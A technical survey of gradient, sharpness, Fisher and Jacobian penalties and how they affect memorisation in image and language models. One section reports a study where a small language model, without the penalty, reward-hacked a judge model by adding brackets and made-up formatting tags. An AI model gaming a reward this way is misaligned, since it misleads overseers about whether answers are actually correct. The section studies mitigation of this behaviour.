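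Explicit gradient regularisation adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2$ to the loss, where γ is the penalty strength. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compute the derivative of $\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2$ with a finite difference:

$$\frac{\nabla\mathcal L\bigl(w+\epsilon\nabla\mathcal L(w)\bigr)-\nabla\mathcal L(w)}{\epsilon}.$$

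To use finite differences, the program computes the usual gradient, takes a step uphill, computes the gradient again and subtracts the first gradient from the second. This requires about six matrix multiplications per layer, compared with nine for double backpropagation. Training residual networks was more than twice as fast with finite differences as with double backpropagation.

Finite differences also gave better test accuracy than the exact penalty, with the best results at fairly large steps of about ε = 0.1. The approximation therefore has a useful effect that the exact penalty lacks. When γ equals ε, the original gradient cancels out of the update, leaving only $\nabla\mathcal L(w+\epsilon\nabla\mathcal L(w))$, the gradient at the uphill point. Karakida and colleagues found the best accuracy close to this setting, which is nearly the same as sharpness-aware minimisation.

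### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose surroundings also have a low loss:

$$\min_w\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal L(w+\delta).$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights $w$. It approximates the point where the loss is highest by taking a step of length ρ along the gradient, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. To first order, the highest loss is $\mathcal L(w)+\rho\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rVert$, so SAM penalises the gradient's norm rather than the squared norm.

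1-SAM, the version most relevant to memorisation, takes a separate uphill step for each example. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, the gradients average to zero and the batch version has no penalty, while 1-SAM has an average penalty of 3ρ. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, report that the batch version gains little over ordinary training unless the batches are small, and that 1-SAM gains the most in practice.

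They also doubt that flatness explains the gains. With wrong labels in the training set, test accuracy peaks well before the network reaches any minimum. To find the cause, they split each weight gradient into two factors, the error in the output and the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. They call the second factor the network Jacobian, which is different from the input Jacobian. Applying SAM's uphill step to the second factor alone kept nearly all the benefit.

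A two-layer linear network, $f(x)=v\cdot z$ with $z=Wx$, suggests why. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $v$ is $z$, so SAM's uphill step shifts $v$ by a multiple of $z$. This adds a multiple of $zx^\top$, the derivative of $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ with respect to $W$, to the update of $W$. SAM therefore shrinks the hidden activations and, by a similar argument, the last layer's weights. Smaller last-layer weights would also reduce input sensitivity, but smaller activations constrain $W$ only in the directions of the training inputs.

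### The Fisher penalty

The Fisher penalty limits the average squared weight gradient, but with labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the training set. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, define it as the trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$, an approximation to the loss's curvature with respect to the weights:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\lVert\nabla_w\ell(x,\hat y)\rVert^2 .$$

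This is a per-sample quantity, but Jastrzębski and colleagues penalise the squared norm of the batch's average gradient and update the penalty's gradient only every ten steps. They list this approximation as a limitation, although they found the two quantities strongly correlated.

Sampling the labels explains much of that correlation. For any input, the gradient averaged over the network's own label probabilities is exactly zero:

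$$\sum_{\hat y}p(\hat y\mid x)\,\nabla_w\bigl(-\ln p(\hat y\mid x)\bigr)=-\nabla_w\sum_{\hat y}p(\hat y\mid x)=0 .$$

Products between different examples therefore cancel on average, so the expected batch penalty is the per-sample penalty divided by $B$. A larger λ can offset that factor without also magnifying a shared gradient, but the estimate is still noisy.

In logistic regression, the Fisher penalty for one example is $p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert^2$. It falls from $0.25\lVert x\rVert^2$ at a predicted probability $p$ of 0.5 to $0.007\lVert x\rVert^2$ at 0.993. Like the loss gradient, it has little effect on an example the network has already memorised, so it must act while the network is still learning. This fits Jastrzębski and colleagues' finding that the penalty helped much less when they introduced it late in training.

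Experiments also compared the Fisher penalty with an input-gradient penalty, using correct labels and a learning rate 10 to 30 times too small. The Fisher penalty gave higher test accuracy in four of five settings. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-11 network, accuracy was 36.9% with no penalty, 45.3% with the input-gradient penalty and 49.9% with the Fisher penalty. The two penalties are not interchangeable, but their effects overlap, since the input-gradient penalty also lowered the Fisher trace early in training.

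### A weight-gradient penalty against reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward, which is often another model's judgement. The model can raise its score by exploiting errors in that judgement, which is called reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses Karakida and colleagues' finite difference to reduce it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that inflated rewards often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot, and that penalising the weight gradient steers training towards flatter regions.

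They trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge, and then measured the share of test answers that were actually correct:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Usual penalty for moving away from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to add brackets and made-up formatting tags that raised the judge's score. In a separate experiment on harder mathematics problems, the penalty increased the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. This slowdown was minor because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

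The theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which clearly applies to text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour a wrong answer if the reward is flat around it. A memorised response could be one such answer. A penalty on the average gradient is also poorly suited to picking out individual examples.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

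Many of these methods aim for flatness, or low curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* derives an approximate bound on the loss's input gradient from the trace of the Hessian, which measures this curvature. The bound applies to squared error near a minimum, and it also depends on the largest loss on any training example. Once the network fits every example, that loss is close to zero, so the bound shows only that fitted examples have small input gradients, which is already known.

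In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem, which is that the directions in weight space used for memorisation look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. The loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharply curved, because a small change in the relevant weights destroys the memory. But different examples depend on different directions, so only the directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature in the average.

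Suppose ten of the 1,000 examples in a training set are memorised. Each memorised example has a curvature of 100 in a direction of its own, and all 1,000 examples have a curvature of 5 in a shared direction. For a memorised example, its own direction is 20 times sharper than the shared one. But averaged over the training set, its own direction has a curvature of only 100/1,000 = 0.1, so the shared direction is 50 times sharper.

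To find these directions in real models, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, an approximation that builds the curvature of each weight matrix from two averages:

$$F_W\approx\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],$$

where $a$ is the layer's input, $g$ is the backward signal and ⊗ combines every direction of one with every direction of the other. They ranked the resulting parts of each matrix by curvature, kept the sharpest and removed the rest. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, they edited the feed-forward part of three layers. The share of memorised training passages that the model still reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of memorised historical quotations, it fell to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for an earlier method that had to train on examples of memorised text.

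The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86% on recalling facts and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one problem, it correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160 but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Facts and arithmetic also seem to rely on narrowly used directions, so removing flat directions affects more than memorised passages.

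The result was cleaner for an image model trained with 10% random labels. The edit cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

These findings make flatness an unreliable proxy for low memorisation, to a degree that depends on how flatness is measured. In the example with 1,000 training examples, a penalty on the sharpest direction of the average loss would act only on the direction all the examples share, not on the ten memorised examples. The trace sums the curvature in all directions, so it includes the memorised examples, but they contribute only 1 of its total of 6. Training could lower the trace more by flattening the shared direction.

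## Results on images with wrong labels

Training a network on deliberately wrong labels is the most direct way to test whether a penalty reduces memorisation. In one experiment, penalising differences between the network's predictions for crops and flips of the same image greatly improved accuracy on new images. In another, a network trained with a penalty on the input gradient still memorised most of the wrong labels.

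### Why wrong labels make a clean test

The researcher replaces some training labels with random ones, trains the network, and counts how many of the random labels it outputs for their images. Because these labels are random, a network that has not trained on an example has a 1% chance of matching its label when there are 100 classes. Feldman's memorisation score subtracts that chance, so the average score over the corrupted examples is the training accuracy on them minus one percentage point, or about 0.89 if the network outputs 90% of the random labels. A single training run gives this average, whereas Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of runs to score ordinary examples.

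The calculation fails if the wrong labels follow a pattern. If 40% of the deer images in a training set are labelled "horse", a network can learn that deer are often labelled as horses and match some of the wrong labels without memorising any particular image.

Accuracy on new images is a less direct measure of memorisation. Suppose 80% of the labels in a ten-class set are replaced with labels drawn at random from all ten classes. Then 28% of the cat photographs still have the label "cat", and 8% have each of the other labels. A network that outputs the most common label among similar photographs will classify most cats correctly, while one that fits every label separately will make many more mistakes. Less memorisation should therefore raise test accuracy, but so can a better network or training schedule.

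### Large gains from a consistency penalty

Luo and colleagues penalised the squared difference between a network's predictions for two randomly altered versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a 28-layer wide residual network for 200 epochs, altering the images with random crops and horizontal flips. The penalty strength λ rose from zero over the first five epochs to 300 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on CIFAR-100. They kept these values at every noise level, so they did not need clean data to tune λ. They report that a wide range of values worked about as well.

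The table compares their test errors with those of generalised cross-entropy, a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels:

| Labels replaced | CIFAR-10, consistency penalty | CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, consistency penalty | CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 19.5% | 33.2% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 12.9% | 25.7% | 38.2% |
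| 60% | 6.4% | 17.5% | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| 80% | 13.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% | 52.3% |

With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, the penalty gave an error of 13.3%, compared with 32.1% for the best earlier result. The earlier result came from a different network, ResNet-34, which was already less accurate when all the labels were correct. That difference in accuracy is too small to explain the gap on CIFAR-10, but it matters on CIFAR-100, where 80% label noise raised the error by 26 points with the consistency penalty and by 24 points with generalised cross-entropy.

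A fairer comparison is with a method that used the same network and learned a weight for each training example, using 1,000 images with clean labels. At 40% label noise, its error was 13.1% on CIFAR-10 and 38.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.1% and 25.7% for the consistency penalty.

Comparing networks trained with and without the penalty gives the best evidence that the penalty itself helped. Luo and colleagues changed labels to one particular wrong class, such as from "truck" to "automobile" in CIFAR-10, or from each class to the next in CIFAR-100. With 40% of the labels changed, the penalty raised test accuracy from 78.2% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.1% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100. With 10% changed, it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on CIFAR-100.

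The same comparison on ImageNet used ResNet-50 and a λ of 50. At 40% noise, the error was 29.8% with ordinary training and 26.8% with the penalty. With correct labels, it was 23.5% and 23.3%. The noise raised the error by 6.3 points without the penalty and 3.5 points with it. On WebVision, a collection of 2.4 million web images with naturally occurring label errors, the penalised network had an error of 27.3%, against 29.2% for the best earlier method. No result is reported for ordinary training of the same network on WebVision, so the penalty's share of that improvement is unknown.

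These are all measures of generalisation. Luo and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels the networks fitted. They do report "label precision", which is the share of correct labels among the training examples with the lowest loss (the lowest 60% when there is 40% noise, for example). The penalty raised this share, but a network that has memorised every label can still score well if its loss is slightly higher on the wrong ones. Test accuracy during training is better evidence. It fell in later epochs with ordinary training, as happens when a network starts to fit wrong labels, but did not fall with the penalty. The penalty very probably reduced memorisation, though by an unknown amount.

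### Crops and flips are large changes

Luo and colleagues explain their results in terms of the Jacobian, because their penalty estimates the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm when the Gaussian noise is very small. But crops and flips are not small changes to the input. For example, shifting a vertical white line, one pixel wide on a black background, sideways by one pixel changes as many pixel values as moving it to the other side of the image.

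A network can also be insensitive to flips but highly sensitive to other changes. For example, a network could output $100(x_1+x_2)$ for an image with two pixels. Flipping the image swaps the pixels and leaves the output unchanged, so the consistency penalty is zero. The gradient is (100, 100), so the squared norm of the Jacobian is 20,000.

They argue that random augmentation measures the Jacobian along the set of natural images. This makes sense for slight shifts and rotations, but an image cannot be flipped slightly. Their results are therefore better evidence for consistency under augmentation than for a small Jacobian.

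The consistency penalty may even work because it uses large changes to the image. A Jacobian penalty allows a network to memorise a wrong label as long as the output is flat around the image, whereas the consistency penalty compares points much further apart. With the usual padding of four pixels, a CIFAR image has 81 possible crops, or 162 counting flips. A network can still avoid the penalty by giving all 162 versions the wrong label, but it must then learn the wrong answer over a much larger region. While the network's prediction is still uncertain, the penalty pushes it towards the same answer for every version, and correctly labelled images of the same class probably move it towards the right one.

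On CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise, Luo and colleagues calculated the share of images for which a nearly invisible change alters the predicted class, a measure introduced by Arpit and colleagues. The share was lower with the penalty than with the other methods tested. But Arpit and colleagues had found that this share rises when a network begins to fit random labels. Anything that stops a network fitting them would keep the share low, so low sensitivity could be a result of less memorisation rather than its cause. Training the same networks with small Gaussian noise in place of crops and flips would help to settle this, but Luo and colleagues do not report doing so.

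### Counting the wrong labels a network fits

Jastrzębski and colleagues compared an input-gradient penalty with other methods on CIFAR-100, after replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with labels drawn at random from all 100 classes. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-52, and tried six settings of each method.

The Fisher penalty limits the weight gradient, calculated with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A variant draws the labels uniformly from all the classes. Mixup is an established method that does not penalise gradients. It trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

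With 25% of the labels redrawn, the networks had these training accuracies in the final epoch:

| Method | VGG-11, original labels | VGG-11, random labels | ResNet-52, original labels | ResNet-52, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 73.7% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 97.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 72.7% |
| Fisher penalty | 79.5% | 4.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Random-label gradient penalty | 81.8% | 5.0% | 74.2% | 2.9% |
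| Mixup | 73.1% | 8.3% | 77.7% | 4.2% |

The input-gradient penalty lowered the mean memorisation score on the random labels from about 0.99 to 0.88 for VGG-11, but by only 0.01 for ResNet-52. The Fisher penalty lowered the score to 0.03 in both networks.

The test accuracies show a similar divide. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured these at the point in training when validation accuracy was highest, which already protects every method from some of the damage done by late memorisation:

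| Method | VGG-11, 25% noise | VGG-11, 50% noise | ResNet-52, 25% noise | ResNet-52, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 30.1% | 53.3% | 43.4% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 45.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 43.0% |
| Fisher penalty | 60.2% | 51.3% | 58.3% | 48.0% |
| Random-label gradient penalty | 58.5% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 50.1% |
| Mixup | 52.3% | 39.2% | 61.6% | 51.7% |

Even on images with wrong labels, less memorisation did not always come with higher test accuracy. In ResNet-52 with 25% noise, mixup and the Fisher penalty led to almost the same share of random labels being memorised, but test accuracy was 3.3 points higher with mixup. The random-label penalty led to the least memorisation, but its test accuracy was lower than that of either other method. In VGG-11, the input-gradient penalty raised test accuracy by 4 points, although the network still fitted 89% of the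 random labels.

The Fisher penalty also stopped the networks from fitting about a fifth of the original labels. Some of those images may be the rare but genuine examples that Feldman argues a network needs to memorise. But VGG-11's accuracy on the original labels was still 19 points higher than on new images. That gap corresponds, by Feldman's identity, to a mean memorisation score of very roughly 0.19 on correctly labelled examples, far above the 0.03 on randomly labelled ones. A network can therefore fit almost no wrong labels and still memorise many correct ones, which matters for privacy.

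Neither gradient penalty was clearly faster. In earlier tests with correct labels, the input-gradient penalty changed the time per epoch by −11% to +63%, depending on the network. The Fisher penalty added 9% to 69%, with its gradient recalculated only every ten steps to save time. The 11% decrease suggests that these timings are noisy.

### Why the input-gradient penalty did so little

This is probably partly because the input-gradient penalty uses the given label, so a network can lower the penalty by fitting a wrong label.

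The Fisher penalty uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the given labels. Early in training, these predictions are spread over many classes, so the drawn labels are nearly random, much like the corrupted labels. Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that penalising the gradients for such labels weakens the influence of the corrupted examples and slows how quickly the network learns them. The random-label variant gives similar results, which supports this explanation.

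The measured weight gradient was larger on examples with random labels than on the others, and a stronger Fisher penalty reduced this difference. Early in training, the gradients from the two groups also pointed in partly opposite directions, so a step towards fitting the random labels tended to undo progress on the correct ones. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 50% wrong labels, the weight gradients of corrupted examples were spread over more directions than those of clean examples for much of training. One would expect this if a network has to learn each wrong label separately.

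The input-gradient and Fisher penalties differ in both the derivative and the label they use. Testing a penalty on the ordinary weight gradient, computed with the given labels, would help to separate the effects of these two differences. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this penalty on correctly labelled data, where VGG-11 reached 47.4% test accuracy, between its results with the other two penalties, but they do not report results for it with wrong labels.

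The opposite combination, an input gradient with random labels, could be more interesting. A random label usually disagrees with the prediction, so the loss gradient would stay large on examples the network has already fitted, unless the logits became less sensitive to the input. Jastrzębski and colleagues' formula for their random-label penalty shows a derivative with respect to the input. This is probably a misprint, because the text calls it the "mini-batch gradient", their name for the weight gradient. If the formula is right, though, an input penalty reduced memorisation almost as much as the Fisher penalty did.

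The input-gradient penalty may also have been too weak. In VGG-11, it lowered accuracy on random labels by 4.4 points for every point lost on the original labels, while the Fisher penalty lowered it by 4.7. A stronger input-gradient penalty might have lowered accuracy on random labels further at the same ratio. But this would be of little use if it also lowered validation accuracy, and in ResNet-52 the penalty had almost no effect.

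### Sharpness-aware minimisation and the other Jacobian

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resists label noise, and Baek and colleagues attribute this to the network Jacobian, the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. In a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, this Jacobian is $x$, whereas the Jacobian with respect to the input is $w$. Their result is therefore not a direct test of input sensitivity.

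They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels to a different class. They applied SAM's uphill step, taken separately for each example, either to the whole weight gradient or to just one of its two factors, the error in the output and the network Jacobian:

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% |
| SAM on the output error only | 54.1% |
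| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

The weak result for the output error is surprising, because that part explains SAM's benefit in linear models. There, SAM multiplies an example's gradient by

$$\frac{1+e^{z}}{1+e^{z-C}},$$

where $z$ is the logit in favour of the given label and $C$ is the step size times the length of the input. With $C=1$, the gradient of a well-fitted example ($z=3$) grows 2.5-fold, while that of a badly fitted one ($z=-3$) grows by only 3%. Networks tend to fit correct labels first, so this gives the correctly labelled examples more influence for longer. Baek and colleagues observed the same reweighting in ResNet-18, but removing it hardly changed the accuracy.

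The last row of the table shows a test of the alternative explanation, that SAM helps by keeping the last layer's weights and the activations entering it small. Penalising the size of both directly recovered about half of SAM's gain. With correct labels, the same penalty added only about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM, so it reproduces more of SAM's resistance to label noise than of its general benefit.

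Small weights and activations keep the logits small. The loss on a correctly classified image then stays well above zero, so the image continues to influence training, and the loss on a badly fitted image cannot grow as large. The network therefore learns more of the correct labels before it starts to fit the wrong ones. The table gives peak accuracies during training, which show that SAM improves this order of learning but do not measure how many wrong labels the network has memorised by the end.

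A penalty on the logits' input Jacobian might have a similar effect. In a ReLU network without biases, the logits equal the Jacobian multiplied by the input, so shrinking the Jacobian also limits the logits. The penalty could therefore reduce memorisation of wrong labels by limiting the network's confidence, even if the output still changed sharply between neighbouring images.

### What this means for the input penalty

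The evidence for penalising the input gradient of the loss is discouraging, as it reduced memorisation slightly in one network and hardly at all in the other. This result does not necessarily extend to other input penalties, because the logit Jacobian, unlike the loss gradient, does not depend on the given label. Penalising the logit Jacobian could still leave wrong labels memorised in flat regions, and neither Luo and colleagues nor Jastrzębski and colleagues report how many random labels a network fits under such a penalty.

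When wrong labels are the main problem in an image collection, the Fisher penalty, mixup and consistency under augmentation are all better supported by results than a Jacobian penalty. The case for adding a Jacobian penalty to them is based on the slope argument and on correlations between sensitivity and memorisation. It does not yet include a measurement of how many wrong labels the penalty prevents a network from memorising.

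## Results on language models

Like the experiments on images, those on language models do not show whether penalising the Jacobian reduces memorisation. The most thorough trial found that a Jacobian penalty improved accuracy, calibration and robustness, but did not measure memorisation. A separate trial counted memorised sequences, but it penalised the weight matrices instead of the Jacobian, and the penalty did not help on ordinary text.

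### Fine-tuning with Jacobian and Hessian penalties

JACHESS, a method by Jukić and Šnajder, penalises each layer's Jacobian and Hessians with respect to the embedded input. It estimates the Jacobian's norm from random directions. A Hessian is the matrix of one output's second derivatives with respect to the input, which measure how fast the slope changes. A layer has one Hessian for every number it outputs, so JACHESS penalises only a small random sample of them.

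The experiments covered five models, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Training on the larger tasks used at most 10,000 examples. The two largest models were fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank updates to the weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. Each score is an average over five runs, and the GLUE average combines accuracy with other measures on which 1 is perfect.

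The penalty can be applied to the training examples or to a separate set of 1,000 unlabelled texts. In the second case, training alternates between lowering the task loss on labelled examples and lowering the penalty on the unlabelled texts. Llama 2's average score rose from 0.868 without a penalty to 0.876 with the penalty on training examples and 0.895 with it on unlabelled texts. The extra text alone probably does not explain the larger gain, because continuing Llama 2's pre-training on unlabelled text gave only 0.875.

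The version of the penalty that gives better accuracy may not reduce memorisation, because it never measures sensitivity at the training examples. It can affect a memorised example only if smoothing the network around other texts also smooths it around that example.

### Most of the gain came from the Hessian

JACHESS's results say less about Jacobian penalties than the headline scores suggest. Jukić and Šnajder also ran the method with no Hessians, which leaves a Jacobian penalty on every layer, and they tested Hoffman and colleagues' penalty on the logits. The table gives average GLUE scores, with every penalty applied to unlabelled texts:

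| Model | No penalty | Jacobian of the logits | Jacobian of every layer | Jacobian and Hessian of every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.764 | 0.783 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.698 | 0.739 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.846 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.895 |

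Across the five models, the full method added 0.030 to the score on average, while the Jacobian penalty on every layer added only 0.004. In all three OPT models, penalising every layer's Jacobian did slightly worse than penalising the logits alone. In Llama 2, the logit penalty lowered the score to 0.863 on unlabelled texts and 0.852 on training examples.

Jukić and Šnajder used the same λ for both parts, so the Jacobian part might do better with a λ tuned for it alone. Sampling more Hessians per layer did not always improve the score. Llama 2 scored 0.886 with five, 0.895 with ten and 0.880 with fifty.

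The Hessian part limits the curvature of a layer's features. Feature curvature differs from input loss curvature, which tends to be high for memorised images, because the loss also depends on the label and on how well the model fits it.

### Penalising the layers that are already smooth

Jukić and Šnajder tried several ways of dividing the penalty among the layers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the Jacobian norm of each layer and used it to set that layer's λ. The best scheme gave the strongest penalty to the layers that were already smoothest:

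| Where the penalty acts | Llama 2's average score |
|---|---|
| Logits only | 0.874 |
| All layers equally | 0.883 |
| Mostly the smoothest layers | 0.895 |
| Mostly the steepest layers | 0.819 |

The best scheme sets each layer's penalty strength with a softmax, which can make the strengths very unequal. For example, if three layers had norms of 1, 2 and 5, a softmax of the negative norms would give them 72%, 27% and 1% of the total penalty. Using the positive norms instead would put 94% on the third layer, which is the steepest. In Llama 2, concentrating the penalty on the steepest layers lowered the score well below that of the model with no penalty.

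Steep layers may be necessary, for example to tell apart sentences that differ by one word. If some of that steepness also stores memorised examples, the penalty weighting that is best for accuracy would barely reduce it. No one has tested where these models store memorised examples, so this is only a possibility.

Jukić and Šnajder compared these schemes on the same development sets they used for their main results. This may have slightly inflated the scores of the chosen settings, though the differences between the schemes are large.

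### Robustness, calibration and training time

The smoother models also performed better on corrupted text. When Jukić and Šnajder replaced 20% of the tokens with a marker for an unknown word, Llama 2 scored 0.786 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.829 after JACHESS. Much of this gap was already present on intact text. The corruption lowered the score by 0.082 after ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.066 after JACHESS, so the penalty made the model more robust, but by less than the final scores suggest. This is still useful evidence that smoothing a model's response to embeddings also makes it less sensitive to changes in whole tokens.

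The gains extended to related data. With JACHESS, a Llama 2 model trained to recognise paraphrases in pairs of questions scored 0.861 on pairs of news sentences, compared with 0.790 without it.

Calibration improved even more. When a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 to its answers, about 80% of them are right. Across six yes-or-no tasks, the average gap between Llama 2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.034 to 0.017. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.167 to 0.089.

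None of these results measures memorisation. The fine-tuned models output a class or a score instead of text, so the usual test for verbatim memorisation does not apply. Jukić and Šnajder could have measured label memorisation, for instance by planting wrong labels or comparing training accuracy with accuracy on new data, but they did neither.

The 3.2-fold slowdown for Llama 2 comes from runs with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 unlabelled texts. Assuming that the extra time grows in proportion to the number of unlabelled texts, Jukić and Šnajder calculate a factor of

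$$1+\frac{3.2-1}{10}=1.22$$

when the unlabelled set is a tenth the size of the training set. They did not measure this second figure. By the same formula, a task with 2,500 training examples and 1,000 unlabelled texts would take 1.88 times as long. A Jacobian penalty alone would take less time.

### Stronger penalties on very small models

JACHESS smoothed pre-trained models. In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) applied a Jacobian penalty to small models trained from scratch, and it made their predictions worse.

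The data were synthetic physical signals rather than text. They came from sums of sine waves, damped oscillators, and the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection. Raju divided the range of each signal into 256 bins so that a model could predict the next bin as a language model predicts the next token. He trained a 3.4-million-parameter transformer and a 4.5-million-parameter hybrid of attention and long convolutions. He added a penalty to the usual loss, equal to λ times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the hidden representation, with λ set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.

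As λ rose, so did a score for the stability of the representations, but the loss on validation data rose too:

| Model | Stability, no penalty | Stability, strongest penalty | Validation loss, no penalty | Validation loss, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| Hybrid | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

For the transformer, the rise in loss is equivalent to going from a choice among 2.2 equally likely bins to a choice among 2.9, which is a large increase for a 0.024 gain in stability. The hybrid gained almost as much stability and its predictions stayed nearly perfect, with loss rising from 0.002 to 0.003. Raju concludes that the trade-off is intrinsic to training on discrete tokens, but the hybrid's small rise in loss is weak evidence for that.

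The stability score is also an indirect measure of sensitivity. It averages four quantities, only two of which compare the representations of original and altered signals. The other two measure whether random halves of the representation, or of the dataset, have a similar structure. A network could therefore become much less sensitive to its input without the score changing much.

Chaotic data may account for some of the harm to predictions. In the Lorenz system, two nearly identical starting points soon lead to different futures, so an accurate model has to respond to small differences, as in Novak and colleagues' example of weather forecasting. Small differences can matter in language too, where adding "not" can reverse the right answer. But the loss in the table averages all three kinds of signal, and Raju did not test for memorisation, so the sweep shows only that a penalty can improve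 one kind of stability while harming predictions.

### An earlier penalty on the hidden state

A Jacobian penalty had cost a language model some accuracy five years earlier, in a trial with a very different purpose. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, wanted to speed up deep equilibrium models. Instead of passing the input through a stack of different layers, these models use a single layer $f$ and look for a hidden state $z^\star$ that the layer leaves unchanged:

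$$z^\star=f(z^\star;x).$$

A solver finds this state by evaluating the layer repeatedly. If the layer's output changes sharply with its hidden state, the solver needs many evaluations or fails. Bai and colleagues therefore penalised the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to $z$, which they estimated using one random vector per example.

They trained models with 98 million parameters on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. "Normalisation first" and "last" refer to where the layer normalises its values:

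| Model | Perplexity | Layer evaluations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 18-layer transformer | 24.1 | – | 1× |
| Equilibrium model, normalisation last | 24.0 | 30 | 3.1× |
| The same with the penalty | 24.9 | 12 | 1.5× |
| Equilibrium model, normalisation first | Training failed | 30 | 3.1× |
| The same with the penalty | 24.5 | 14 | 1.6× |

This is a rare case of a Jacobian penalty making training faster. The penalty added computation at each step but saved more by shortening the search for $z^\star$. Simply stopping the unpenalised model's solver after 12 evaluations raised perplexity to 29.2. Because the penalty could hurt accuracy, Bai and colleagues applied it only at randomly chosen steps and strengthened it gradually.

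The result is weak evidence about sensitivity to the input. For example, the layer $f(z;x)=0.9z+x$, where $z$ is a single number, has the solution $z^\star=10x$. If the solver just repeats the layer, each evaluation shrinks the remaining error by 10%, so cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 evaluations. The layer $0.5z+5x$ has the same solution but needs only 10 evaluations, because its slope with respect to $z$ is lower. In both cases, the output changes ten times as fast as the input. Bai and colleagues similarly found that a small model trained on a curve learned almost the same function from input to output with or without the penalty. A network that had memorised its training data could therefore satisfy this penalty without forgetting any of it.

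### Testing a weight penalty on planted sequences

Testing whether regularisation prevents verbatim memorisation requires planting sequences in the training data and checking whether the model reproduces them. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) did this with 17 methods, three of which act during training. One of these, spectral norm regularisation, penalises the largest singular value of each weight matrix. It is only a rough substitute for a Jacobian penalty, but the stated reason for using it is the same: large singular values can make a network overly sensitive to its input.

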